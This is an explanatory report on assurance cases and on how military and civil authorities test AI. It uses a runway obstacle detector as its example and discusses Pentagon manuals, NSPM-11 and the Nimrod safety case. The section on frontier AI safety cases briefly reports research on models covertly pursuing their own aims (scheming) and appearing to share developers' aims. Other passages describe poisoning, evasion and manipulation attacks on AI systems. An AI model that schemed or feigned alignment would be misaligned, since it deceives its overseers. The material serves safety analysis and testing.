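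- In October, IBTimes UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) described a reported plan to hold back the findings until after the elections of 3 November.

The UN mission's finding is serious, but "reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard of proof than a criminal court would require. The finding also concerns the conduct of the United States as a whole and doesn't establish what the software contributed.

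Even if the Pentagon has good reasons to keep some intelligence secret, it could let independent investigators with security clearance examine the records and publish their conclusions, as Brundage and colleagues propose for AI companies. Those investigators would need to know what Maven displayed to each person who handled the target, and how long each person spent on it. Outsiders can't tell whether Central Command kept those records.

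## Joining evidence into an assurance case

Suppose the runway detector has passed its staged landings, its tests in changed conditions and its accountability drills. A manager deciding whether to fly without a human watching still needs to know whether these results together justify doing so. An assurance case joins them into one structured argument. It divides a top claim into sub-claims, divides those further where necessary, and gives evidence for each of the lowest-level claims.

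For the runway detector, the top claim could be that version 4.2 is acceptable for unattended landings on the twenty listed runways, in daylight with at least five kilometres of visibility, until the next software change. "Acceptable" means the detector causes at most one collision in two million landings, which is its half of the overall limit, and named people can explain any collision.

| Sub-claim | Evidence | Why the evidence supports it | What else must be true |
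|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability: it misses an obstacle in at most 1 in 1,000 landings where one is present | 2,995 staged landings without a miss | A detector worse than the limit would have less than a 5% chance of this result | The landings match real use, and all of them used version 4.2 |
| Robustness: in light rain or low sun, with a dirty lens or a misleading pattern, it reports the obstacle or declares its view unusable in all but 1 in 1,000 such landings | 2,995 successful landings under each change, and a search for misleading patterns | The same calculation applies to each change | The tested rain, sun angles, dirt and patterns are as bad as those in use |
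| Accountability: staff can explain a past landing within one working day | 20 successful drills out of 20 | Organisers planted some of the incidents, so they knew the right answers | Records of ordinary flights are as complete as those in the drills |

The argument also needs a reason why the three sub-claims together establish the top claim. For collisions, the reason comes from the engineers' hazard analysis, in which 1 miss in 1,000 corresponds to one collision in two million landings. The analysis holds only if the airfield records are right and the engineers have identified every way the detector could cause an accident.

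Setting the case out like this shows where it is likely to be weak. The robustness tests need almost 12,000 landings, which would take more than three years at ten a day. An operator would probably simulate most of them, and would then need a sub-claim that the simulator matches reality.

### Two ways to draw the argument

Engineers usually draw a case as a tree that branches down from the top claim. *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) as the most widely used notation. The main alternative is claims-argument-evidence (CAE). The CAE shapes in the table come from a software tool described in *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024).

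| Part of the case | GSN | CAE | Runway detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Goal (rectangle) | Claim (oval) | It misses at most 1 obstacle in 1,000 |
| Reason a step holds | Strategy (parallelogram) | Argument (rounded rectangle) | The zero-failure rule |
| Evidence | Solution (circle) | Evidence | The log of 2,995 landings |
| Condition on the step | Context, assumption or justification | Side-claim | Every landing used version 4.2 |

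The two notations can express the same argument, but they treat conditions differently. A condition written as a side-claim needs its own support, such as start-up codes that show which version ran. In GSN, an author can record the condition as an assumption, which is quicker but makes the condition easier to leave unchecked.

Neither notation stops people from leaving out the reasoning. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) criticise a published CAE example that links evidence to the claim that an AI system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" with no argument in between. Diagrams also become hard to review as they grow. Yu and colleagues mention that the case for an air traffic control system may exceed 500 pages and cite nearly 400 other documents.

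### A claims-based process for the Pentagon

If engineers write the case only after testing, they may find that their evidence doesn't fit their claims. Kapusta and colleagues propose a process for US military AI that starts with the claims. It has three phases:

- **Prepare.** Developers describe the mission need, the system, its AI components and who will be accountable for it. They write sub-claims under a standard top claim that the system will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. They also decide what evidence each claim needs and how reviewers will accept or reject the case.
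- **Establish.** They assess the system, fix problems, check the fixes and add the results to the case. They repeat this until the stakeholders accept the case for the top claim.
- **Maintain.** Once the system is in use, they monitor it and reassess it at regular intervals and after major changes. A new risk can send them back to an earlier phase.

A single assurance case should reveal problems that specialist teams miss when they work separately. In one of the paper's examples, security testers look for ordinary software weaknesses while a safety board checks a robot's mechanical parts. Neither team notices that an attacker could use a misleading image to make the robot move dangerously. Programmes can also reuse existing safety and security reports in the case instead of repeating tests.

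The process leaves the most contentious decisions to each programme. It sets no acceptable level of risk and doesn't specify who should review a case. Developers write the rules for accepting their own case, and no step requires them to get an independent review or look for evidence against the system. Kapusta and colleagues say practical use will need more detail, and they describe no programme that has tried the process.

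### Doubts and defeaters

A well-organized argument tree can still be wrong if the people who built it looked only for supporting evidence. A defeater is a specific reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step in the argument. Defeaters are central to Assurance 2.0, a method that Bloomfield and Rushby have developed since 2020. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), the paper that introduced the method, says that existing assurance cases had served traditional safety-critical systems well but were working poorly for autonomous systems driven by machine learning.

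The method aims for "indefeasible" confidence. Reviewers must be confident that the top claim is true and also that no overlooked or unresolved doubt could change that judgement. Anyone can attach a doubt to any part of the case. Until someone resolves it, the software treats that part and every claim that depends on it as unsupported, so a single open doubt can block the top claim. Four doubts about the runway detector might turn out as follows:

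| Doubt | What investigators find | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Some staged landings used the wrong software | Version 4.1 ran on 120 of the 2,995 landings | Sustained: the operator discards those landings and stages 120 more |
| The detector relies on shadows, so it will miss objects under cloud | It missed nothing in 900 staged landings under thick cloud | Refuted: the explanation stays in the case for later reviewers |
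| A storm could wash a hole in the runway, which the detector isn't required to report | The requirements cover only objects | Sustained: after heavy rain, no aircraft lands until someone has inspected the runway |
| A deer could run onto the runway too late for the aircraft to abort | Engineers estimate at most one such collision in 50 million landings | Accepted as a residual risk, with a manager's name and reasons |

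The doubt about software versions is an undercutting defeater, which weakens the support for a claim without showing it is false. The storm is a rebutting defeater, because it gives a reason to think the top claim is false. Reviewers can challenge a defeater in turn, for instance by arguing that the detector depends on texture rather than shadows.

Some engineers instead use eliminative argumentation, in which they list the reasons why the top claim could be false and try to refute each one. This helps against confirmation bias, but the list can be incomplete, like a list of hazards.

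The indefeasibility standard has a similar weakness, since nobody can directly check that no doubts were overlooked. A case may have no open defeaters because the search was thorough or because nobody searched. As with adversarial tests, reviewers need to know who searched, how, and for how long.

In *Defeater Cards* (2026), Gohar, Hunter and colleagues propose a standard way to record defeaters, which are doubts about an assurance case. They surveyed 46 papers on assurance cases and related documentation, derived 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, and designed a card that covers what the doubt is, why it matters, who raised it, when and where it applies, and how engineers responded. They filled in cards for a small drone and a computer program built from DNA, and released 12 more from seven safety-critical systems.

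The drone example resembles the runway detector. Its assurance case assumed that combining radar, a camera and radio position reports would detect other aircraft more reliably. In some conditions the sensors disagreed, and the drone alternated between "avoid" and "ignore". The card lists partial obstruction of the view, radar clutter and glare as triggers, but the main remedy only stops the camera from pointing too close to the sun. A reviewer can spot this mismatch quickly because the card shows the causes and the remedy together.

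Gohar and colleagues found that several published defeaters were too vague to be useful, amounting to "Unless it doesn't work." They also warn of "defeater hacking", in which authors fill a case with easy doubts and leave out serious ones. They have not yet tested the cards with users, so the two examples show that the format can be used but not that it helps reviewers find more problems.

### Whether confidence can be a number

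In *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0* (2022), Bloomfield and Rushby argue that no single measurement can give the strength of a whole case, though managers may want one. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), they set out four ways of judging a case: logical soundness, probability (the most disputed of the four), resistance to challenge, and the risks that remain.

Suppose a case needs ten claims to be true, and assessors are 95% confident in each. If the claims are independent, their confidence in all ten should be:

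0.95<sup>10</sup> ≈ 60%

If the claims may be related in unknown ways, the worst possibility is that the ten doubts never overlap. Confidence in all ten is then guaranteed only to be at least:

1 − (10 × 0.05) = 50%

To guarantee 95% confidence in the whole case, assessors would need 99.5% confidence in each claim. At that level, the zero-failure rule requires about 5,300 clean landings instead of 2,995. Even this calculation is optimistic, because a test's confidence level isn't the probability that the claim is true.

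Bloomfield and Rushby used to recommend both calculations, but no longer do so for general use. Both give very low figures for large cases and take little account of how the argument works. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they choose the calculation according to how the sub-claims support the claim above them:

| Relationship between sub-claims | Calculation | Example |
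|---|---|---|
| All of them are needed | Multiply the confidences, or add the doubts | Three claims at 95% give 86% if independent, and at least 85% otherwise |
| They are independent evidence for the same claim | Multiply the doubts | Doubts of 5% and 10% become 0.5%, so confidence is 99.5% |
| Each covers a different part of the risk | Average the confidences, weighted by share of the risk | 90%, 95% and 80% for hazards with 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk give 90.5% |
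| One covers only what another already covers | Take the higher confidence | 95% and 90% give 95% |

Assessors then multiply the result by their confidence in any side-claim. Oddly, this can mean that extra evidence lowers their confidence. In the paper's example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and automated analysis of the code gives 90%. Together they give 99.5%, but the assessors are only 90% confident that the two methods are independent, so the final figure is just under 90%, lower than for testing alone. Even if the two methods overlapped completely, the last rule in the table would still give 95%.

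Other researchers use Bayesian belief networks, which are diagrams of uncertain statements with arrows showing which depend on which. They can represent a fault that undermines several pieces of evidence at once. For example, a bug in the program that marks the detector's reports as right or wrong could spoil the results of both the staged landings and the simulations. The drawback is that assessors have to estimate many probabilities, including 32 for a single true-or-false statement that depends on five others.

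Dempster-Shafer theory lets assessors leave some of their belief undecided. Suppose a reviewer assigns 70% to the reliability claim being true and 10% to its being false, and leaves 20% undecided. Belief in the claim is 70%, and its plausibility, the most belief that the evidence allows, is 90%. The method distinguishes evenly balanced evidence from no evidence, whereas an ordinary probability of 50% could mean either.

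Dempster's rule combines the judgments of reviewers who assessed independent evidence. If one reviewer assigns 70% to a claim being true, 10% to it being false and 20% to undecided, and a second assigns 60%, 20% and 20%, the rule multiplies the two sets of figures. It then discards the combinations that contradict each other, which hold 20% of the total weight, and rescales the rest to sum to 100%. The result is 85% true, 10% false and 5% undecided.

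The rule can fail badly when sources conflict. Suppose one investigator is 99% sure that glare caused a miss and gives dirt a 1% chance. Another is 99% sure that a software fault caused it and also gives dirt 1%. The rule assigns 100% to dirt, because it is the only cause that both investigators considered possible.

NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway examined 12 proposed techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or related methods, and one used weighted averages. Graydon and Holloway reproduced the original examples where they could, then varied them, and found implausible results for nine techniques. In one case, confidence that a list of hazards was complete fell from 99.9% to 0.01%, but the calculated confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90.0%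 to 86.4%.

Averaging can also hide a weak claim. Nineteen claims at 95% and one at 5% average 90.5%, but nobody should accept an argument that depends on the 5% claim. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the techniques need more validation before anyone uses them to help decide whether to field a critical system. Only two of the 12 techniques had been empirically assessed.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that assessors should calculate confidence only after resolving all defeaters and accepting every step as logically sound. Assessors who did this would have rejected the claim held at 5%. In the hazard-list example, Bloomfield and Rushby's method multiplies by the confidence in the list, so the result falls almost to zero. They think numbers are useful for comparing arguments and finding where more evidence would help most.

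This reply handles extreme cases well, but moderately weak claims less well. If assessors accept one claim at 60% alongside nineteen at 95%, the average is still 93%. They would notice the weak claim from the individual figures, but not from the average. Bloomfield and Rushby also support their method with worked examples, whereas Graydon and Holloway had asked for controlled experiments or historical studies.

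Barrett and colleagues take a similar position on numbers in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025). They doubt that Assurance 2.0 can give an absolute probability for a top claim, but think comparisons could help with deployment decisions. They also cite interviews with 19 practitioners, in which Assurance 2.0, Bayesian networks and Dempster-Shafer theory were each named by no more than two people as a way to gain confidence. The practitioners mostly relied on peer review, checklists and searches for defeaters.

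A rough number can still show why a small doubt matters. Let P be the confidence that the argument is right. Bloomfield and Rushby give the overall risk as:

overall risk = P × (risk if the argument is right) + (1 − P) × (risk if it is wrong)

Suppose the runway detector causes one collision in two million landings if the argument is right. If the argument is wrong, the detector might miss a fifth of obstacles and cause one collision in 10,000 landings. With 95% confidence in the argument, the overall risk is about 5.5 collisions per million landings, eleven times the detector's limit. Nearly all of that risk comes from the 5% chance that the argument is wrong. The operator may therefore gain more from limiting the harm in that case, for example by adding a radar, than from further reducing a miss rate that is already low if the argument is right.

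### Safety cases for frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, have also taken up safety cases, which are assurance cases about safety. Anthropic and Google DeepMind include them in their safety frameworks, and the UK AI Security Institute made them a research topic in 2024.

Feakins and colleagues compared this work with established safety engineering and found that most of it addresses only whether a finished model is safe to release. The typical argument is that developers tested the model and found no dangerous behaviour. The researchers point out that in aviation, test flights only add to an argument based on careful decisions throughout the design.

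An alternative, sketched in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), has the top goal that a frontier system doesn't lead to catastrophic impact. Its two hazards are that the model helps someone make weapons of mass destruction and that the model only appears to share its developers' aims. For each hazard, the argument covers controls during development, at release and afterwards.

The sketch draws on published research and isn't a case for any particular model, so it shows where evidence would go but not that the evidence is sufficient. For example, the paper cites research by OpenAI and Apollo Research in which a training method cut scheming, or covert pursuit of the model's own aims, from over 10% to under 1%. The paper suggests a developer might accept the remaining scheming as residual risk. Whether that is reasonable depends on how often the model acts and how much harm a single act could do.

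Evidence from development may also be weaker for AI than for aviation, because developers may know only that a training method improved a model's test results, in which case the argument still depends on testing.

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) describes an attempt to adapt the form of the argument to AI. Lee, Zhu and colleagues, most of them at Australia's national science agency, identify several ways AI differs from conventional systems. Developers discover many of a model's capabilities only after training, there may be no agreed right answers to test against, and users may have no control over a supplier's changes to a model. The researchers classify the claims, arguments and evidence in AI safety cases and offer reusable patterns for common problems. They apply their approach to a government system that evaluates tenders.

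When there are no right answers to test a system against, one pattern is to argue that the AI adds no more risk than the existing process. For a system that scores tenders, the case could compare its scores with those of human evaluators. Such an argument can justify replacing the old process, but it doesn't show that either process is good. If the human evaluators favour large companies, a system that agrees with them will too.

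### The Nimrod safety case

The main objection to assurance cases is that people can write them to justify a decision they have already made. On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire in mid-air over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft type, with the defence company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

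The Nimrod safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. The official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review*, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" that was full of errors and missed the key dangers. The inquiry concluded that the safety case had been the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

The underlying problem was a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* explains that the safety case was written to show from old documents that the aircraft was safe, not to find gaps in its safety. That record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 30 years without a disaster would by themselves support only a 75% chance of another ten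 without one, and an ageing aircraft may become more dangerous.

Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the review, said in a 2017 speech that military safety cases had produced a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Their faults, he said, included excessive length, obscure language, routine outsourcing, too little input from operators, and audits that checked only the process. Better diagrams would not have fixed most of these faults, because a GSN diagram could have presented the same documents as support for the claim "the aircraft is safe".

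### Challenging the case

The review recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", but according to Feakins and colleagues, the Ministry of Defence rejected the idea. A new name might have encouraged authors to look for dangers, but it wouldn't have given anyone the time or authority to act on them.

Independent challenge is a stronger remedy, although the Nimrod case shows that appointing an independent adviser isn't enough. For the runway detector, the operator could hire a separate team to argue that the aircraft should not fly. The team would need access to the raw data and enough time to run its own tests, and its fee should not depend on its conclusion. The operator would have to resolve each serious defeater the team found or have a named manager accept the risk in writing.

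Language models could make such reviews cheaper. Yu and colleagues asked four models, all since superseded, to review four published assurance cases for systems such as driving software and a pump for pain medication. They used four criteria and three styles of instruction, and ran every combination five times to produce 960 reviews. One human expert rated them all.

With detailed instructions, the models usually described problems clearly. DeepSeek-R1, for example, flagged that the pump's case offered no evidence for its claim to prevent overdoses, though a simple program could also find a claim with nothing underneath it. The models sometimes referred to parts of a case that didn't exist, and they missed duplicated labels even when told to list them. Their ratings of the cases hardly agreed. Agreement ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, on a scale where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is what chance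 would produce.

Yu and colleagues conclude that human reviewers are still needed. Newer models may do much better, but even a clear and useful review can miss a serious flaw. The experiment couldn't measure the most important ability, finding those serious flaws, because nobody had a full list of the flaws in each case.

Evidence that human challenge works is also mostly indirect. Bloomfield and Rushby cite the safety record of airliners in support of conventional assurance, but that record reflects design rules, standards, inspections and decades of accident investigations as well as challenges to arguments. The interviews with practitioners show that searching for defeaters is common, but they do not show that it prevents accidents.

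Researchers could test these remedies by planting known flaws in copies of an assurance case, as organisers plant incidents in an accountability drill. Some reviewers would check the case as usual, while others would try to defeat it, with the same time and documents. Researchers would then compare how many planted flaws each group found and how many false alarms it raised, to see whether deliberate challenge finds more of the problems that matter.

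## How military and civil authorities test AI before use

An operator can draw up an assurance case for itself, but most safety-critical systems also need permission from an authority with its own rules about evidence. In civil aviation that authority is a regulator, independent of both the maker and the operator. Armed forces mostly write the rules for the equipment they buy and use. The US military has published unusually detailed rules for testing AI, and in 2026 it came under orders to adopt AI faster. (The Department of Defense has also called itself the Department of War since September 2025, so its documents use both names.)

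### Four stages of military testing

CDAO, the Pentagon's AI office, divides AI testing into four stages. If an air force bought the runway detector, each later stage could reveal faults the earlier ones missed.

| Stage | What testers examine | A fault that might first appear here |
|---|---|---|
| Model testing | The trained network alone, on stored images | It misses grey crates on concrete |
| System integration | The network on the flight computer, with the camera and data link | Engineers compressed the network to fit the computer, and it now misses small objects |
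| Human-system testing | The aircraft and the people who use it | Remote pilots override correct warnings because they misread the display |
| Operational testing | An ordinary unit on realistic missions | Ground crews at a dusty airfield smear the lens when they clean it |

The tests that need the fewest resources come first. A computer can check thousands of stored images in minutes, while a realistic mission needs an aircraft, a crew and an airfield. But if a fault appears in the last stage, developers may have to retrain the network and then repeat the earlier stages.

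Developmental testers help a system's developers find faults and check the system against its specification. Operational testers, who are independent of the developers, judge whether a military unit can carry out its mission with the system. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the rules for operational and live-fire testing of AI. Live-fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage it can do.

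Under the manual, operational testing "must include" tests of the model inside the complete system and "may include" tests of the model alone. This priority makes sense because troops depend on the whole system. But operational testing involves few missions, so a fault that affects 1 landing in 500 will probably not show up in 50 landings. Testing the model alone is the easiest way to look for such a fault, and testers who skip it lose that chance.

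For human-system testing, the manual requires testers to evaluate how well users can predict what the system will do, including outside the conditions it was built for. Testers must also evaluate whether users notice unexpected behaviour and react in time. For example, testers of the runway detector could make it report a clear runway when a truck is plainly visible, and count how many pilots abort the landing.

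Live-fire testers must try attacks on the AI itself, including poisoning, which corrupts the data that developers use, and evasion, which fools the system in use. The manual also tells testers to help write the contracts, so that they get the training data, the trained model and enough detail about the training to check the developer's results.

### Four kinds of dataset

Manual 5000.101 separates the data for an AI system into four sets:

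- **Training data** teach the model. Testers may not use them to judge how it will perform in operations.
- **Validation data** come from the same population as the training data. Developers use them to follow the model's progress and adjust settings such as how fast it learns.
- **Test data** show what the model can do once training is complete. Developers and testers share them, so that both evaluate the model in the same way.
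- **Independent test data** have no example in common with the other three sets, and the developers never see them.

The fourth set exists because developers can unintentionally fit a model to a test. Suppose they train 100 versions of the runway detector, each of which misses 1 obstacle in 50, and test them all on the same 200 images of obstacles. Each version has less than a 2% chance of detecting every obstacle, but if the results are independent, there is an 83% chance that at least one version will. The developers could deliver that version and truthfully report no misses, even though it would miss an average of four obstacles in 200 new images.

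Withholding the images prevents this only if testers also limit how often they report scores. If they report a score after every attempt, developers can pick the best of 100 versions without seeing the images. The manual suggests enlarging the independent set over time, which helps but doesn't limit the number of attempts.

The independent set has to represent real operations, using existing material such as the scenarios in defence plans. It also has to include erroneous inputs and examples unlike the training data, to test robustness. These aims conflict if testers report a single score. Including many unusual examples will lower the score below what the detector would achieve on ordinary missions, but if there are only a few, testers will learn little about how it handles unexpected inputs. Testers can avoid this by reporting separate scores for ordinary and unusual examples.

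The manual leaves each programme to decide how much testing is adequate, and sets no minimum dataset size or pass mark. It gives two examples of measures. One compares the test data with the training data, since a test that closely resembles the training data is too easy. The other checks whether the data include combinations of features that occur in real operations, such as low sun on wet concrete.

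### What the manual leaves out

Manual 5000.101 focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers, as they do for the runway detector. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, or to generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The department planned to add both once it had mature test procedures for them. The manual still tells testers to plan for "hallucinations", a term for false or nonsensical output from generative models.

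The addition had not appeared by July 2026, when the Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications*, the official list of such documents, still showed the original version of 9 December 2024 with no changes. For those 19 months, the military's main manual for operational testing of AI had nothing specific to generative systems, the kind of AI the military was trying hardest to adopt. The department's general rules for software still apply, so these systems are not exempt from testing.

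The gap is hard to close because testing with the four datasets works only if each input has a right answer and someone knows what the model has already seen. A runway either has a crate on it or doesn't, but a request to summarise an intelligence report has many acceptable answers and many subtly bad ones. Companies also train large language models on much of the public internet and rarely disclose exactly what they used, so testers can't easily confirm that an independent test set doesn't overlap with the training data. To avoid overlap, they would have to write new material and keep it secret.

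### Guidebooks and British policy

Two Department of Defense guidebooks from 2025 cover the developmental testing that comes earlier. The February guidebook, on AI-enabled systems, calls for early measurement of how people and the system work together, whether users trust it to the right degree, and whether it behaves in ways nobody programmed. Measuring these early means the results can still change the design and the plan for using the system, which helps avoid the expensive rework that late discoveries cause. The September guidebook, *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), covers systems that act with little or no human involvement.

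Exceptions to Manual 5000.101 need approval for programmes on the Pentagon's oversight list, but testers can depart from a guidebook without permission. Even good advice may therefore have little effect on a programme that is short of time. *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a Military.com article, describes an audit by GAO, Congress's audit agency, that found a similar weakness in the department's general test policies. They were not fully consistent with leading practices in product development, such as involving testers early, testing repeatedly and collecting user feedback throughout. GAO made 13 recommendations.

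Britain's main policy is Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, from November 2024. It focuses more on who is accountable for a system than on how to divide its test data. Each major defence organisation must appoint a senior officer for responsible AI, and riskier projects need approval from more senior people. This gives an investigator a named person to start with, which Manual 5000.101 does not always do. JSP 936's standard for human control is "appropriate human oversight", as The Cove, an Australian Army website, notes, but two projects could give their operators very different amounts of time to intervene and both claim to meet it.

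### The push for speed in 2026

In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued an AI strategy that called for the military to have new frontier models within 30 days of their public release. It also created a board with the power to waive testing rules and other non-statutory requirements. According to the strategy, moving too slowly is now a greater risk than fielding AI that is imperfectly aligned with its users' aims.

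The board can't waive the federal law that requires major weapons programmes to complete initial operational testing before full production. But the requirement for a withheld dataset comes from Manual 5000.101, which is department policy, so the board could presumably waive it. Many AI projects are too small, or too purely software, to count as major weapons programmes, so they would have few testing requirements that the board could not waive.

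Thirty days is enough for some tests but not for others. Testers can put thousands of written questions to a language model overnight, but a unit that can complete ten realistic missions a day will complete only 300 in 30 days. Even if the system never fails in those 300 missions, the result supports only a claim that it fails at most 1 time in 100. That may be good enough for drafting routine reports but is a poor basis for choosing targets.

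President Trump went further on 5 June. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders defence and intelligence agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make the most advanced models widely available "without delay". It also orders them to assure that all the AI they adopt is designed to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum defines the four terms:

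| Term | Meaning in NSPM-11 | What a tester would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Performs as required, without failure, under given conditions | A maximum failure rate and the conditions |
| Robust | Maintains "a level of performance" in varied circumstances, including outside intended conditions | The level, and a list of circumstances |
| Steerable | People can shape its internal behaviour to pursue given objectives | A way to measure how closely it pursues them |
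| Controllable | People can monitor it and take corrective action | How quickly they must be able to act |

The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* calls this standard precise. The standard is clearer than many statements of principle, especially about control, but testers couldn't fail a system on these definitions alone. The memorandum orders the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to submit standard test methods for review within 120 days (by 3 October), and calls for a test range for national security AI if Congress provides the money. The value of the four words depends on those methods, some of which may never become public.

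According to the Council on Foreign Relations, the previous administration routed frontier model testing through NIST, a civilian body, and companies took part voluntarily. NSPM-11 moves testing into the national security agencies and makes assurance a contract condition, which is easier to enforce than a voluntary promise. However, the agencies that want the models quickly will now also decide whether the tests are good enough.

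### Who may change a fielded system

NSPM-11 also requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially change an AI system the military relies on unless the government knows and approves. The purpose is clear, since a commander can't plan operations around software that a supplier might switch off.

It should also make test results more dependable. Those results apply only to the version tested, and a supplier could no longer update the runway detector without telling the air force.

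But a military that replaces its models within 30 days of each release will approve many large changes itself, and each one calls for new tests. The rule could also delay urgent repairs. If the supplier found that version 4.2 missed grey crates, the air force would want a fix within hours, but it would also want to know that the fix hadn't made the detector miss something else. A contract could meet both needs by letting the supplier send an emergency warning at once, while pilots stop unattended landings and testers check the new version.

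### For and against moving faster

The administration bases its case partly on competition. NSPM-11 argues that earlier bureaucracy slowed adoption and kept the best technology from the troops, while rivals kept fielding their own AI with little regard for human oversight. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) adds that demand for AI is surging within the national security agencies.

There are also technical reasons to approve AI systems quickly. A year-long test may produce excellent evidence, but several better models may have replaced the one tested by the time it ends. Troops who can't get an approved tool may use an unapproved one that nobody has tested. Some faults appear only when many people use a system, so a limited early release can be a useful test, as long as mistakes are easy to notice and correct.

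Critics say the memorandum weakens protections in exchange for speed. EPIC, a privacy group in Washington, says in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights and civil liberties. Senator Elizabeth Warren demanded hearings on whether the rush would leave Americans exposed, according to The Next Web's *Trump orders the military to adopt AI faster, protect models from China*.

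Senator Ruben Gallego made the most specific objection. In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, he warned that compressed testing could lead to attacks on friendly forces and on civilians in countries that host American troops (Gallego, 2026). Such an incident could lead the host country to close its bases or airspace to US forces, so an adversary has a reason to cause one by manipulating a hastily fielded system.

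Testers of a targeting system usually check whether an enemy can hide from it, for instance by covering a tank with a misleading pattern. Gallego's scenario requires the opposite test, in which the tester tries to make a friendly vehicle or a school bus look like a target. A system that does very well on the first test could still do badly on this one.

The case for speed seems strong for tasks where a person will notice an error and can undo it, such as searching manuals or drafting letters. It is much weaker for weapons, where an error may kill people before anyone notices. NSPM-11 applies the same general instruction to both and leaves agencies to judge which barriers are unnecessary. They could judge better if each programme recorded how long every test took and which faults it found. A test that takes three months and has never found a fault is a good candidate for removal, unless it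 checks for a serious failure so rare that even a useful test would usually find nothing.

### The people who do the checking

Faster adoption also creates more work for the offices that oversee testing, and some of them have shrunk or remain understaffed. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered a cut of about half the staff at the operational test office, which wrote Manual 5000.101.

Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, describes a GAO report of 14 October on the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI. In April 2026, 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were still incomplete. CDAO's Responsible AI Division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts in February. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had taken precedence.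 GAO recommended that the department address the staffing shortage and give the council a formal charter.

These figures are good evidence that the Pentagon lacks the staff to carry out its own plan, but weaker evidence about the systems in use. The 64 efforts vary in importance, so the share completed (35, or 55%) is a poor measure of the department's progress towards responsible AI. A programme with skilled testers may also do well without help from headquarters. The shortage matters most for small programmes, which are less likely to have their own AI specialists and so more likely to depend on central advice.

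### Whether the rules for autonomous weapons have changed

Weapons that can choose and attack targets by themselves come under a separate policy, Directive 3000.09, whose current public version is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive sets conditions for developing and using these weapons. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) stresses that US policy does not prohibit them, contrary to some news reports.

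Tests must show that a covered weapon works as expected in realistic conditions, against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures, according to an earlier edition from the Congressional Research Service. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise judgement over the use of force, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls easily. Senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The deputy secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need, but the legal review can't be waived.

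NSPM-11 required the department to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September 2026, and to review it every year. No new version seems to have become public by early December, though the department may have changed its internal rules without announcing it. Until a new version is public, outsiders can judge programmes only against the 2023 text.

The dispute over the update is largely about what counts as a weapon. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system, and that the official definition should change to include it. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, agrees that the definitions need updating but opposes rewriting them from scratch.

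The definition of a weapon affects who has to produce evidence. Suppose a program recommends coordinates to an officer, and a missile is then sent to them. If only the missile counts as a weapon, testers can pass it for hitting the coordinates it was given, and nobody has to show that the program picks the right ones. In the Minab school strike, the missiles apparently worked as designed. CSIS's change would help close that gap, but only if the tests also included the officers, since a person's quick approval can make an automated choice look like a human one.

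### Learning assurance in civil aviation

While military operational testers mainly assess what a finished AI system can do, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) also asks developers to show that each step in building the model was sound, an approach it calls learning assurance. This continues the aviation tradition of demanding a more rigorous development process when errors would do more harm.

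Conventional aircraft development follows a V. Engineers work down from requirements to code, then up again through tests of each part and finally the whole system. EASA's process for machine learning has a second V, so it looks like a W:

| Direction | Step | Runway detector |
|---|---|---|
| Down | Set requirements and prepare the data | Limits on misses, and images that cover every listed runway |
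| Down | Plan the learning, then train the model | The network's design, the training method and the measures of success |
| Up | Verify the trained model | Performance and stability on images not used in training |
| Down | Install the model | Conversion of the network to run on the flight computer |
| Up | Verify the installed model | The same tests again, on the flight computer |
| Up | Verify the data, the learning and the requirements | A final check that the images really covered the operating domain |

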